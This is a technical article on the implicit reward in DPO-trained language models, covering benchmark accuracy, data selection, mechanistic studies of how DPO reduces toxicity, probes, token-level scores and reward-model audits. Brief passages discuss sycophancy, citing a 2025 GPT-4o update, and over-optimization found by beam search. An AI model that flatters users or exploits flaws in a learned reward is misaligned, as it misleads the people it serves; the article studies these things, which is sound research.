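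Another variant suggests that using token probabilities isn't a problem in itself. It shows a language model the question and the response, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, rather than the probabilities of the words in the response. After UltraFeedback training, its accuracy was 71.4% on ordinary test pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones, close to the explicit model's.

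### Benchmark scores

Comparisons of finished models give the same ranking, although they control for less. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four acceptable responses in different styles. For each response, they had a language model write a prompt that the response would fit better than the other three. In a task on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation that teenagers at a safety workshop would follow. No response is best for all four prompts, so the scorer has to take the prompt into account.

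| Scorer | Accuracy on pairs | Picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (explicit) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The difference of nearly 15 points between the Skywork and DPO models can't be attributed to the kind of score, because Skywork's developers used different preference data and a different starting model, and built their model specifically to judge responses. The two Tülu models are a fairer comparison because they share a backbone, and the gap between them is about half as large. However, they may have learned from different preference pairs. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so the ranking may not hold for requests from real users.

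The implicit reward may be at a particular disadvantage on this benchmark because it measures only what preference training changed. If the fine-tuned model could already match its style to a request, the policy and the reference model both have that ability, and its effect largely cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. An explicit reward model that starts from the same fine-tuned model can still use that ability.

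Published scores for DPO models don't always use the ratio. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under realistic disturbances, sets the reference model's probability to 1 when that model is unavailable. This leaves only the policy's log-probability, so the score, like SimPO's, also reflects what the model learned before preference training.

Preventing DPO from lowering the probability of chosen responses can make its scores less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several variants on UltraFeedback and on two datasets not used in training, after correcting the scores for length. Two of the variants were designed to prevent this drop in probability. One adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, and the other, DPOP, adds a penalty when a chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Both lost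 more accuracy than the other methods.

### Uses for an imperfect judge

The implicit reward requires no extra training, so developers have tried it in several tasks that would otherwise need a reward model, including labeling new data. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several responses to each new prompt, a scorer picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this with Gemma 2B. Ordinary DPO had given a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Iterative DPO raised it to 11.1% with the implicit reward as the scorer and to 13.9% with an explicit reward model. The implicit reward improved the policy it came from, but only by about a quarter as much as the explicit model did.

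Scoring responses with the implicit reward is more attractive when better labels are expensive. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the log ratio in place of a trained reward model, with no further annotation, when a weaker model helps train a stronger one. Other developers use the log ratio to grade the steps of a solution when they have labels only for whole solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a mismatch in this use, because training fits only the total score for a response, while grading steps relies on partial scores.

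Researchers have also used the implicit reward to choose training data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used an existing DPO model based on Llama 3 8B, along with its reference model, to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair in a dataset. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and trained other models on them. The table compares this selection with a random 10% and with the full dataset. The first three columns give the accuracy of explicit reward models on RewardBench, and the last three give length-corrected win rates of DPO policies on AlpacaEval 2.

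| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All data | Selected 10% (DPO) | Random 10% (DPO) | All data (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones every time. For DPO, they were about as good as the full data or better. For reward models, the full data gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets, and much higher accuracy on Skywork's reasoning pairs (83.5% against 61.4%). Qi and colleagues write that their selection beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model results it does so in 11 of 20, counting each section of RewardBench and the total.

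They rank the gaps by signed value, so the first pairs selected are those where the implicit reward most strongly contradicts the label, although they describe the selected pairs as difficult ones on which the scorer is unsure. If the implicit reward contradicts more than a tenth of the labels, as it did in the UltraFeedback tests above, all the selected pairs are ones where it contradicts the label. DPO's gradient gives such pairs the most weight, which may be why they are useful for training. The method's success is therefore good evidence that the gap helps identify which pairs to train on, but much weaker evidence that the implicit reward identifies the better response.

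A log ratio can also describe how two models differ when no labels are involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 3B with Google's Gemma 2 models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It ranks every token by a weighted log ratio between the two models. "Freedom" ranked at the Llama end and "Love" at the Gemma end, whether the Gemma model had 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Because neither model was trained from the other, the ranking shows which answers each one favors relative to the other, but not which of those preferences came from human labels.

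## What preference training changes inside the network

An implicit reward comes from a network's output probabilities, so it doesn't show how the network computes them. To find out, researchers have studied DPO-trained networks' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text.

Someone inspecting a network might look for a direction in the activations that pushes the output toward what labelers preferred. A more ambitious goal is to find a representation of the labelers, meaning some part of the activations that predicts what they would approve of. A network could have the direction without the representation, since it can move toward polite text without estimating who likes politeness. There is fairly good evidence for such directions, at least for toxic language, but hardly any for a representation of the labelers.

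### Probes, patches and comparisons

A language model builds its hidden representation of a text layer by layer, with each layer adding something to a running total, the *residual stream*. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons, each of which has two lists of weights, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. If $x$ is the residual stream when it reaches a layer, the layer's neurons together add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

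where $f$ is a fixed function that is close to zero for negative inputs. (Newer models use a slightly more complicated formula for $m_i$.) The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text so far, and the value determines what it adds. Some values raise the probability of a recognizable group of words, such as insults.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. If it works, the activations contain that information, but *AntiPaSTO* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the network uses it. To test cause and effect, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they overwrite some of one model's activations with another model's and see how the output changes. They can also compare a model's weights or activations before and after training.

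### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) less toxic. They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the network for neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that promote swear words and others that promote words like "coward" and "disgrace".

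These directions affect what GPT-2 writes. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, an automated detector gave GPT-2's continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453 out of 1. Subtracting the probe's direction from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the score to 0.245. Subtracting the value of a single toxic neuron lowered it to 0.305.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the chosen continuations normally and the rejected ones while a separate technique, guided by the same probe, pushed its activations toward toxicity. No person compared the continuations. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

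This training left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Throughout the network, the cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. But the toxic neurons became less active, because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which made it match the toxic neurons' keys less well. Most of the earlier neurons' values had moved in the opposite direction to this shift. They still contributed to it because most of those neurons had slightly negative activations on these prompts, which reversed the sign of what they added.

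Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. To demonstrate this, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well. This shows that the toxic neurons still work. It is weaker evidence that DPO had acted by reducing their activation, because multiplying their keys would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

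They suggest that the weights barely moved because of the KL penalty. This is possible, but the penalty in RLHF's objective applies to changes in output probabilities, and small weight changes can alter those a lot. The DPO loss also has no separate penalty term. The short training run, about 6,000 pairs, could also explain the small change in weights.

### Most of the effect is outside the toxic neurons

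Activation patching can measure how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a different group from the one behind CPO, did this for GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained each with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs. Then they went back to the original models and set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this should have removed most of the toxicity. The scores come from a different detector, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

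| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Probe direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |

Patching the toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small changes in activation across the whole network. Neurons whose value vectors point toward toxicity tended to become less active, while those whose value vectors point away from it tended to become more active. Yang and colleagues split each of these two sets by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training, which gives the four groups in the table. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity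 more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and somewhat less in Gemma and Llama.

The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity during DPO, which is between 52% and 58% of all the neurons in these layers. Given that definition, patching them should reduce toxicity, so the division into four groups explains less than it seems to. Patching the other neurons, which moved the opposite way, made the models more toxic. These results are still good evidence that DPO's effect is spread widely and is the net outcome of many opposing changes.

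Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without DPO by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how the neuron's value lined up with the probe. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score on all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped slightly less with the real text. In another version, they replaced the probe with the average difference between the network's representations of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "welcome". With 60% of the neurons edited, this beat DPO on Gemma and Mistral and came close on the other two. Neither method refers to a labeler or a preference, so a network can show DPO's effect on toxicity without representing labelers or preferences.

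### Does DPO add a steering vector?

A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that developers add to a network's activations to change its behavior. In the simple case shown in the last column of the table, subtracting the same toxicity direction for every prompt achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim more generally that DPO itself amounts to adding a steering vector.

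The argument for this starts from how a network picks its next token, and *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a short version. Let $h$ be the final hidden representation of the text so far, and let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be the output weights for the preferred and the rejected token. Each token's log-probability is the product of $h$ with its weights, minus a normalizing term that cancels in the difference between two tokens:

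$$\log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y_- \mid x) = h \cdot (e_+ - e_-).$$

Suppose each representation $h$ has only two numbers, and the weights are (1, 2) for "thanks" and (−1, 2) for "idiot". The difference between the weights is (2, 0). If $h$ is (0.5, 3), the log-probability gap is 1, so "thanks" is about 2.7 times as likely as "idiot". Raising the first number in $h$ to 1 would widen the gap to 2, while changing the second number would not affect it. The DPO loss on this pair therefore always pushes $h$ in the direction (2, 0), with a strength that depends on the current gap.

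Extending this to a steering vector for the whole dataset requires further assumptions. Different pairs of tokens have different directions, so responses that differ in many tokens involve many directions. Training also changes $h$ only through the weights, which shift it by different amounts on different texts. *MetaSteer* treats the steering-vector result as an approximation that holds when the changes are small. For toxicity, a single direction may well dominate, because the rejected responses share so much vocabulary. It is less obvious that one direction could cover everything labelers like about a clear explanation or a correct proof.

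Adding a vector in an early layer can alter everything that later layers compute, including whatever the network represents about the world. So the change being a vector doesn't imply that preference training teaches models "to Behave, not to Believe", which is the claim in the subtitle of *D-STEER*.

Other methods train a steering vector deliberately. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) learns one from preference pairs with a loss modeled on DPO's, and *YaPO* (2026) does the same with vectors that combine a small number of more interpretable features. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) takes its direction from the network's activations on preference data. These methods show that a vector can reproduce some of DPO's effects, but they don't show that ordinary DPO training learns one. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation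 of Steering Methods* (2025) advises caution about tying high-level behaviors to a single direction, and even toxicity may need more than one. Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, and most neurons they examined pointed toward toxicity along some of them and away from it along others.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports evidence that preference training makes a *low-rank* change, meaning a few directions can describe it. The experiment compared Llama 3.2 1B with its released Instruct version on 80 pairs from Anthropic's data. Copying activations from the Instruct model into the base model one layer at a time, a technique called patching, made the base model favor the chosen responses more, especially in the middle layers. At layer 9, copying only the four main components of the activations had almost exactly the same effect as copying the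 full activations.

This is weak evidence about DPO. The Instruct model differs from the base model by all of its later training, which Chaudhury describes as supervised fine-tuning, although a figure in the paper labels the model "DPO". The results table lists the four components as accounting for 98.6% of the variation in the activations, while the text puts it at about 15%. If the table is right, the four-component copy was nearly a full copy, so it had to have nearly the same effect. The low-rank result would then show that the activations at that layer are low-rank, but it would not show whether the change from training is also low-rank. A regression meant to identify the important layers kept only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the two models at that layer went with smaller effects.

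In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO. Training effectively changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. But the changed weights were scattered through nearly every weight matrix, and the changes to most matrices were almost full-rank, so they could affect a layer's output in almost every direction.

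Both accounts can be true, because one concerns weights and the other concerns activations. A full-rank change to the weights can shift activations differently for different texts. But prompts that provoke swearing produce similar activations to begin with, so researchers who look only at those prompts will see much the same shift for all of them. A change that resembles a steering vector on such prompts might look nothing like one on a mixture of cooking questions and computer code.

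The detailed studies of toxicity used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and toxicity often shows in a single word. In these models, patching establishes that certain changes in activations are enough to make the output less toxic. Most people who use DPO want better answers in general, and the experiments do not establish how a network stores that broader improvement.

### Telling chosen from rejected responses

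*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* covers a wider range of preferences. It used probes on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after training on UltraFeedback. For each pair, the probe received the difference between the network's activations at the end of the chosen and of the rejected response, and had to tell which was which. In the most informative layer, the accuracies were:

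| Model | Released version | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 92.2% |

The activations already separated chosen from rejected responses fairly well before preference training, and DPO either left that separation unchanged or made it slightly worse. PPO and SimPO left probe accuracy within 0.3 points of its starting value. The KTO figures may not be comparable, because each method's probes used that method's version of the dataset.

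The paper interprets the drop as DPO degrading the network's understanding of preferences. A simpler explanation is that DPO doesn't require the network to collect this information at the end of a response. Its implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens, so no single activation has to contain the total, whereas in an explicit reward model one does.

The probe is itself a small explicit reward model. It is a logistic regression on the difference between two representations, which amounts to the Bradley–Terry rule with $u \cdot h$ as the score, where $u$ is the probe's list of weights. Because $u$ was fitted to 10,000 labeled pairs, the preferences may be in $u$ and not in the network. The network only has to supply features that relate to quality, such as whether a response answers the question or breaks off halfway. An accuracy of 84% shows that such features exist, but not that the network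 has combined them into anything like "what labelers prefer".

The same paper also compared activations with a *crosscoder*, a tool that learns one dictionary of recurring patterns, or features, from which it reconstructs the activations of two models. The dictionary shows which features the models share and which belong to only one. A model and its DPO-trained version shared most features, although DPO had changed the direction of many. The paper attributes the lower probe accuracy to these rotations. But by the end of training, about 95% of the dictionary's features had stopped responding to anything. The paper also describes the activations as coming from the last token of the prompt. If so, they were computed before either response and can't show how the network tells the two apart.

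Standard crosscoders are also not very good at finding features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model to improve this. It suggests, as a hypothetical, that comparing models this way could have caught the sycophancy of an April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release.

### Looking for the labeler

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to looking for a representation of feedback in DPO-trained networks. Its probes predicted from a network's activations whether the feedback in training was positive or negative, with at least 99.8% accuracy on test data. In a separate task, the feedback was a graded score based on VADER, a list of words rated for sentiment. The probes recovered much of that list for at least some models, including Pythia-160M.

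A probe this accurate could be detecting a prediction of approval, or equally some property of the text that correlates with approval. For example, if feedback is based on cheerful words, a probe could predict it from a network that tracks how cheerful a sentence is, even if the network does not represent feedback itself. Attributing the representation to DPO would also require showing that the same probe does worse on the model before training.

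The toxicity experiments show how hard it is to separate the two possibilities. In Lee and colleagues' data, the closest thing to a labeler was the toxicity probe that guided the rejected responses. The probe was a direction in GPT-2's own activations, so GPT-2 contained what it needed to predict the labels before DPO began. Yang and colleagues' probes also detected toxicity with over 91% accuracy in all four models before DPO. In these experiments, the information about toxicity predates preference training, but nothing distinguishes it from a representation of someone who dislikes toxicity. The timing is less clear for broader preferences, because the models in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* were released assistants that had already been through post-training, which for SmolLM3 included training on preference pairs.

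DPO is unlikely to train a network to represent individual labelers, since the records don't identify who made each choice. Sycophancy is a better place to look for a representation of a person's views. It requires some estimate of what the user believes, because the answer a user approves of can differ from the best answer.

Suppose two users ask for the capital of Australia. One says it is probably Sydney, the other says it is probably Canberra, and both get the answer "Sydney". A representation of approval should indicate that the first user will be pleased and the second won't, even though the answer is the same and equally wrong. A direction that only makes the network's tone more agreeable would not distinguish the two users in this way. Researchers could then swap this part of the activations between the two prompts to see whether the network's own answer changes, and repeat the test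 on the reference model. If the reference model has the same representation, DPO didn't create it and at most made the output depend on it more.

None of the studies described here ran this test on a DPO-trained network or isolated a representation of the people whose preferences the network learned.

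## Inspecting a preference model that has no network of its own

Without a reward network, someone who wants to know what the labelers preferred has to work with the loss, the preference data, and the two models that define the implicit reward. Developers often publish only some of these.

### The loss and the data

The loss is the easiest part to inspect because its assumptions are written in a few lines of training code. Those lines show which choice rule the developers used, whether they allowed ties, and how beta enters the loss. They don't show what anyone preferred, since the same code would train a policy to favor insults if the data labeled insults as the preferred responses. The loss is also not part of the deployed model, and knowing only that it was "DPO" may not be enough to interpret the scores, because some developers divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens or add a supervised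 fine-tuning term, and either change affects how to read them.

The preference data contain the choices but not the reasons for them. One way to recover the reasons is to list measurable properties of responses, such as length, number of bullet points or correctness, and fit a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)} = \sum_k w_k\big[f_k(x,y_1) - f_k(x,y_2)\big].$$

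Each $f_k$ is a named property and $w_k$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that people can interpret, because the score is a weighted sum of these properties.

Labelers may often choose the longer response mainly because it is more often correct. Suppose they choose the longer of two responses 70% of the time, in a dataset where exactly one response in each pair is correct and the longer one is correct in 80% of pairs. They choose the longer response 80% of the time when it is correct and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The regression then gives being longer a weight of 0.27 and being correct a weight of 1.12, so it predicts that labelers would pick the longer of two equally correct responses only 57% of the time.

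Some criteria, such as whether a response admits uncertainty, are hard to measure with a simple program. An inspector can instead show a language model a sample of pairs and ask it to propose rules that would explain the choices. The model then applies each rule to pairs it hasn't seen, and the inspector keeps the rules that predict the labels better than chance. This test is essential because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

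Neither method can separate two criteria that always occur together. If the longer response were also the correct one in every pair, we couldn't tell from the data whether labelers cared about length or correctness. The criteria may also have nothing to do with human judgment. For the Olmo 3 pairs, these methods would only find the differences between two Qwen models.

Developers can audit the data before training and without any model. But an audit describes the labels, and the policy may have learned something else from them. Training may have stopped before the policy picked up a criterion, or the policy may have learned a different property that correlates with it. An inspector needs the policy's weights to find out what it learned.

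### Computing the implicit reward

The calculation requires the DPO-trained policy, the reference model and beta:

1. Format the prompt and response as in training, and run both models over them.
2. For each model, add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, including the one that marks its end but none from the prompt.
3. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's and multiply by beta.
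4. Do the same for another response to the same prompt, and compare the two scores.

Suppose beta is 0.1, and the policy gives response P a log-probability of −120 while the reference model gives it −125. For response Q, the figures are −50 and −48. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 for P and −0.2 for Q, so the predicted chance that a labeler picks P over Q is 67%.

Averages of these scores can mislead. The average over the policy's own responses is never negative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the corresponding result for responses that the reference model writes:

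$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big].$$

The average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is never positive. In the example with responses A, B and C and beta set to 1, it is −0.33, while the average over the policy's responses is 0.32. An evaluator who uses the implicit reward to compare the model before and after DPO will therefore always find an improvement on average, whatever the training did.

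The same formula helps explain why chosen responses lose probability during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. If the reference model has learned to write responses like these, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model.

### What the score of one token means

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

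$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

DPO's implicit reward seems to give an inspector more detail than most explicit reward models do, because each token in a response gets its own score. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with Pythia 2.8B, which they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 at a job interview and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of the post to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. When they colored each token by its score, the two false statements stood out and the other tokens' scores hardly changed, even though the training labels had covered only whole summaries.

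To explain what the token scores measure, the paper treats each token as a separate action. Let $s_t$ be the text so far, $a_t$ the next token and $r(s_t,a_t)$ that token's reward. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the *value* of the text so far, which is the reward that the optimal policy can expect from that point on, after the KL penalty. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

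The right-hand side is called the *advantage*. It is how much better things look after choosing the token than they did before.

Suppose the prompt is "Is the Earth flat?" and there are four possible two-word answers. Labelers give a reward of 2 to "No, round" and 0 to the others. At each step the reference model gives both available words a probability of 50%, and beta is 1. The optimal policy then has these scores:

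| Response | Reward | Score of first word | Score of second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, round" | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| "No, square" | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| "Yes, flat" | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| "Yes, level" | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The word "flat" is false but scores zero, because once the answer has begun with "Yes", both ways of continuing are equally bad. Someone who read the token scores as a list of the words labelers disliked would miss "flat".

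Labels on whole responses also can't show which word a labeler objected to. One person might dislike the "Yes" and another might dislike what comes after it, and they would still make the same choices. In general, for any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero once the response has ended, the token reward

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

moves credit between tokens without changing how responses to the same prompt compare. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all these rewards have the same optimal policy and that the log-ratio is one of them. So DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, but its token scores follow one particular way of dividing the credit, which needn't be the labelers' way.

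This theory assumes a perfectly trained policy. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) raises two problems with real policies. First, the scores depend heavily on the probability the policy assigns to each token, and a poorly trained policy can assign a high probability to a bad token. Second, dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. If a rare token's probability falls from one in 100,000 under the reference model to one in a million under the policy, its log-ratio is −2.3, even though neither model was likely to write it.

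A token's score also has an upper limit of $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the reference model gave the right digit in a calculation a 90% chance, and beta is 0.1, the limit is about 0.01. Steps the model could already do before DPO therefore get almost no credit, however important they are to the answer.

The salary example doesn't rule out these problems, because the false words were also surprising, which might explain their scores. A useful control would be to change the post so that the offer really was 250,000 and see whether the token's score recovers. Rafailov and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar picture, of one pair of responses from UltraFeedback, to argue that DPO's token scores are imprecise. Settling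 which view is right would require many responses in which people had marked the errors, not just a few colored examples.

The tokens with the largest scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared token scores at earlier checkpoints with those at the end of a run. The overall ranking of tokens steadily approached the final ranking, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens at different times remained limited. Someone inspecting only an intermediate checkpoint could therefore easily misidentify the tokens that score highest at the end of training.

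Researchers disagree on whether a high or low token score signals a problem. In the salary example, a low score marks an error because training made that token less likely. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, treat high scores in a rejected response as the warning sign, because the policy has become more confident in text that labelers turned down. Their method adds a penalty to the DPO loss for tokens that score far above the response's median. They report higher win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard.

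Both readings can make sense. The first uses the policy to judge a text, and the second uses the labels to judge the policy. But a rejected response can contain plenty of good text. If it solves a problem correctly until the last line, the policy may have been right to become more confident in the earlier lines, so a high score on a token in those lines doesn't show that the token is risky.

Instead of scoring texts that already exist, an inspector can search for the ones that the policy has learned to favor most. Rafailov and colleagues show that looking for the most probable response under the optimal policy is the same as looking for the one with the highest

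$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

They did this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and continues the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the win rate of Pythia's summaries against the human-preferred ones by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as over-optimization, where searching harder for a high score finds flaws in what the policy learned. This is useful for inspection because the search revealed a preference for length.

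### When the reference model is missing

Calculating the implicit reward requires the right reference model, since the same policy has a different implicit reward with each one. If developers release only the finished assistant, outsiders can't calculate it. In that case, *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, and *Reward Auditor* both set the reference model's probability to 1, so the score is beta times the policy's log-probability.

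For responses P and Q, this reverses the preference. P's score falls from 0.5 to −12 and Q's from −0.2 to −5. The policy had learned to favor P, but Q now scores 7 points higher, mainly because it is shorter. The predicted chance that a labeler picks P drops from 67% to about 0.1%.

*RewardBench* (2024) scored 14 real models with and without a reference model to measure the effect. The table shows five of these models, with changes in percentage points. The wrong answers to the hard chat questions are deceptively good.

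| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0% | 62.5% | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B β | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

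Without the reference model, the averages of all 14 models fell by 4.5 to 18 points, and all of them did worse on safety and hard chat. On reasoning, 11 of the 14 did better, some slightly and some by a lot. One plausible reason is that a correct solution is often more probable than an incorrect one even before preference training, so the policy's probabilities alone can often identify it. Whether to refuse a dangerous request depends more on what training changed, and measuring that change requires the reference model.

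The three Qwen models in the comparison scored 25 to 36 points higher on ordinary chat when the evaluators removed the reference model. This could happen if the reference model in the test wasn't the one Qwen's developers had started DPO from. Using the wrong reference model can give worse results than using none, and evaluators couldn't detect the mistake from the scores alone.

Even with the right reference model, the finished assistant may be unsuitable for the calculation if its weights changed after DPO. Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. Comparing a merged model with the reference still gives an implicit reward, but the merged model was not itself trained on any set of labels, and its log-probabilities aren't the average of those of its parts. Reinforcement learning after DPO causes a similar problem, because the log-ratio then includes whatever the later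 stage rewarded. An inspector who wants to exclude that stage needs the model as it was right after DPO.

Only some developers of open models publish that checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so anyone can compute the implicit reward from the DPO stage alone. In both, DPO is followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with a variant of DPO and then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint, so the finished model is not the one that DPO training produced. Hugging Face also published intermediate checkpoints. For Llama 3, Meta released the pretrained models and the finished assistants but not the fine-tuned models in between.

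### Testing a separate reward model

An explicit reward model is much easier to audit than an implicit one. It returns one number for any text, needs no reference model, and can be tested before any policy has trained on it. *RewardBench* describes reward models as the main place where RLHF encodes human values and suggests using them to study whose values those are.

One way to inspect a reward model is to have it score each token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. Researchers have done this with the question about the greatest thing ever, on which Llama and Gemma differed. Sorting the tokens by score shows which answers the reward model rates highest and lowest, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

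A DPO-trained policy and its reference model can produce a similar list with much less computation. A language model calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, so running each model once over the prompt gives a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary. But these are scores for the first token of a response, and a first token can score highly because of what usually follows it.

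Another way to audit a reward model is to change a test pair in a way that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's preference stays the same. *Reward Auditor* uses ten kinds of change: five to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, such as synonyms, translation or extra formatting. For each pair, it calculates how much the reward model's confidence in the better response falls. It then divides the average fall by the standard deviation across pairs and tests whether the result could be due to chance.

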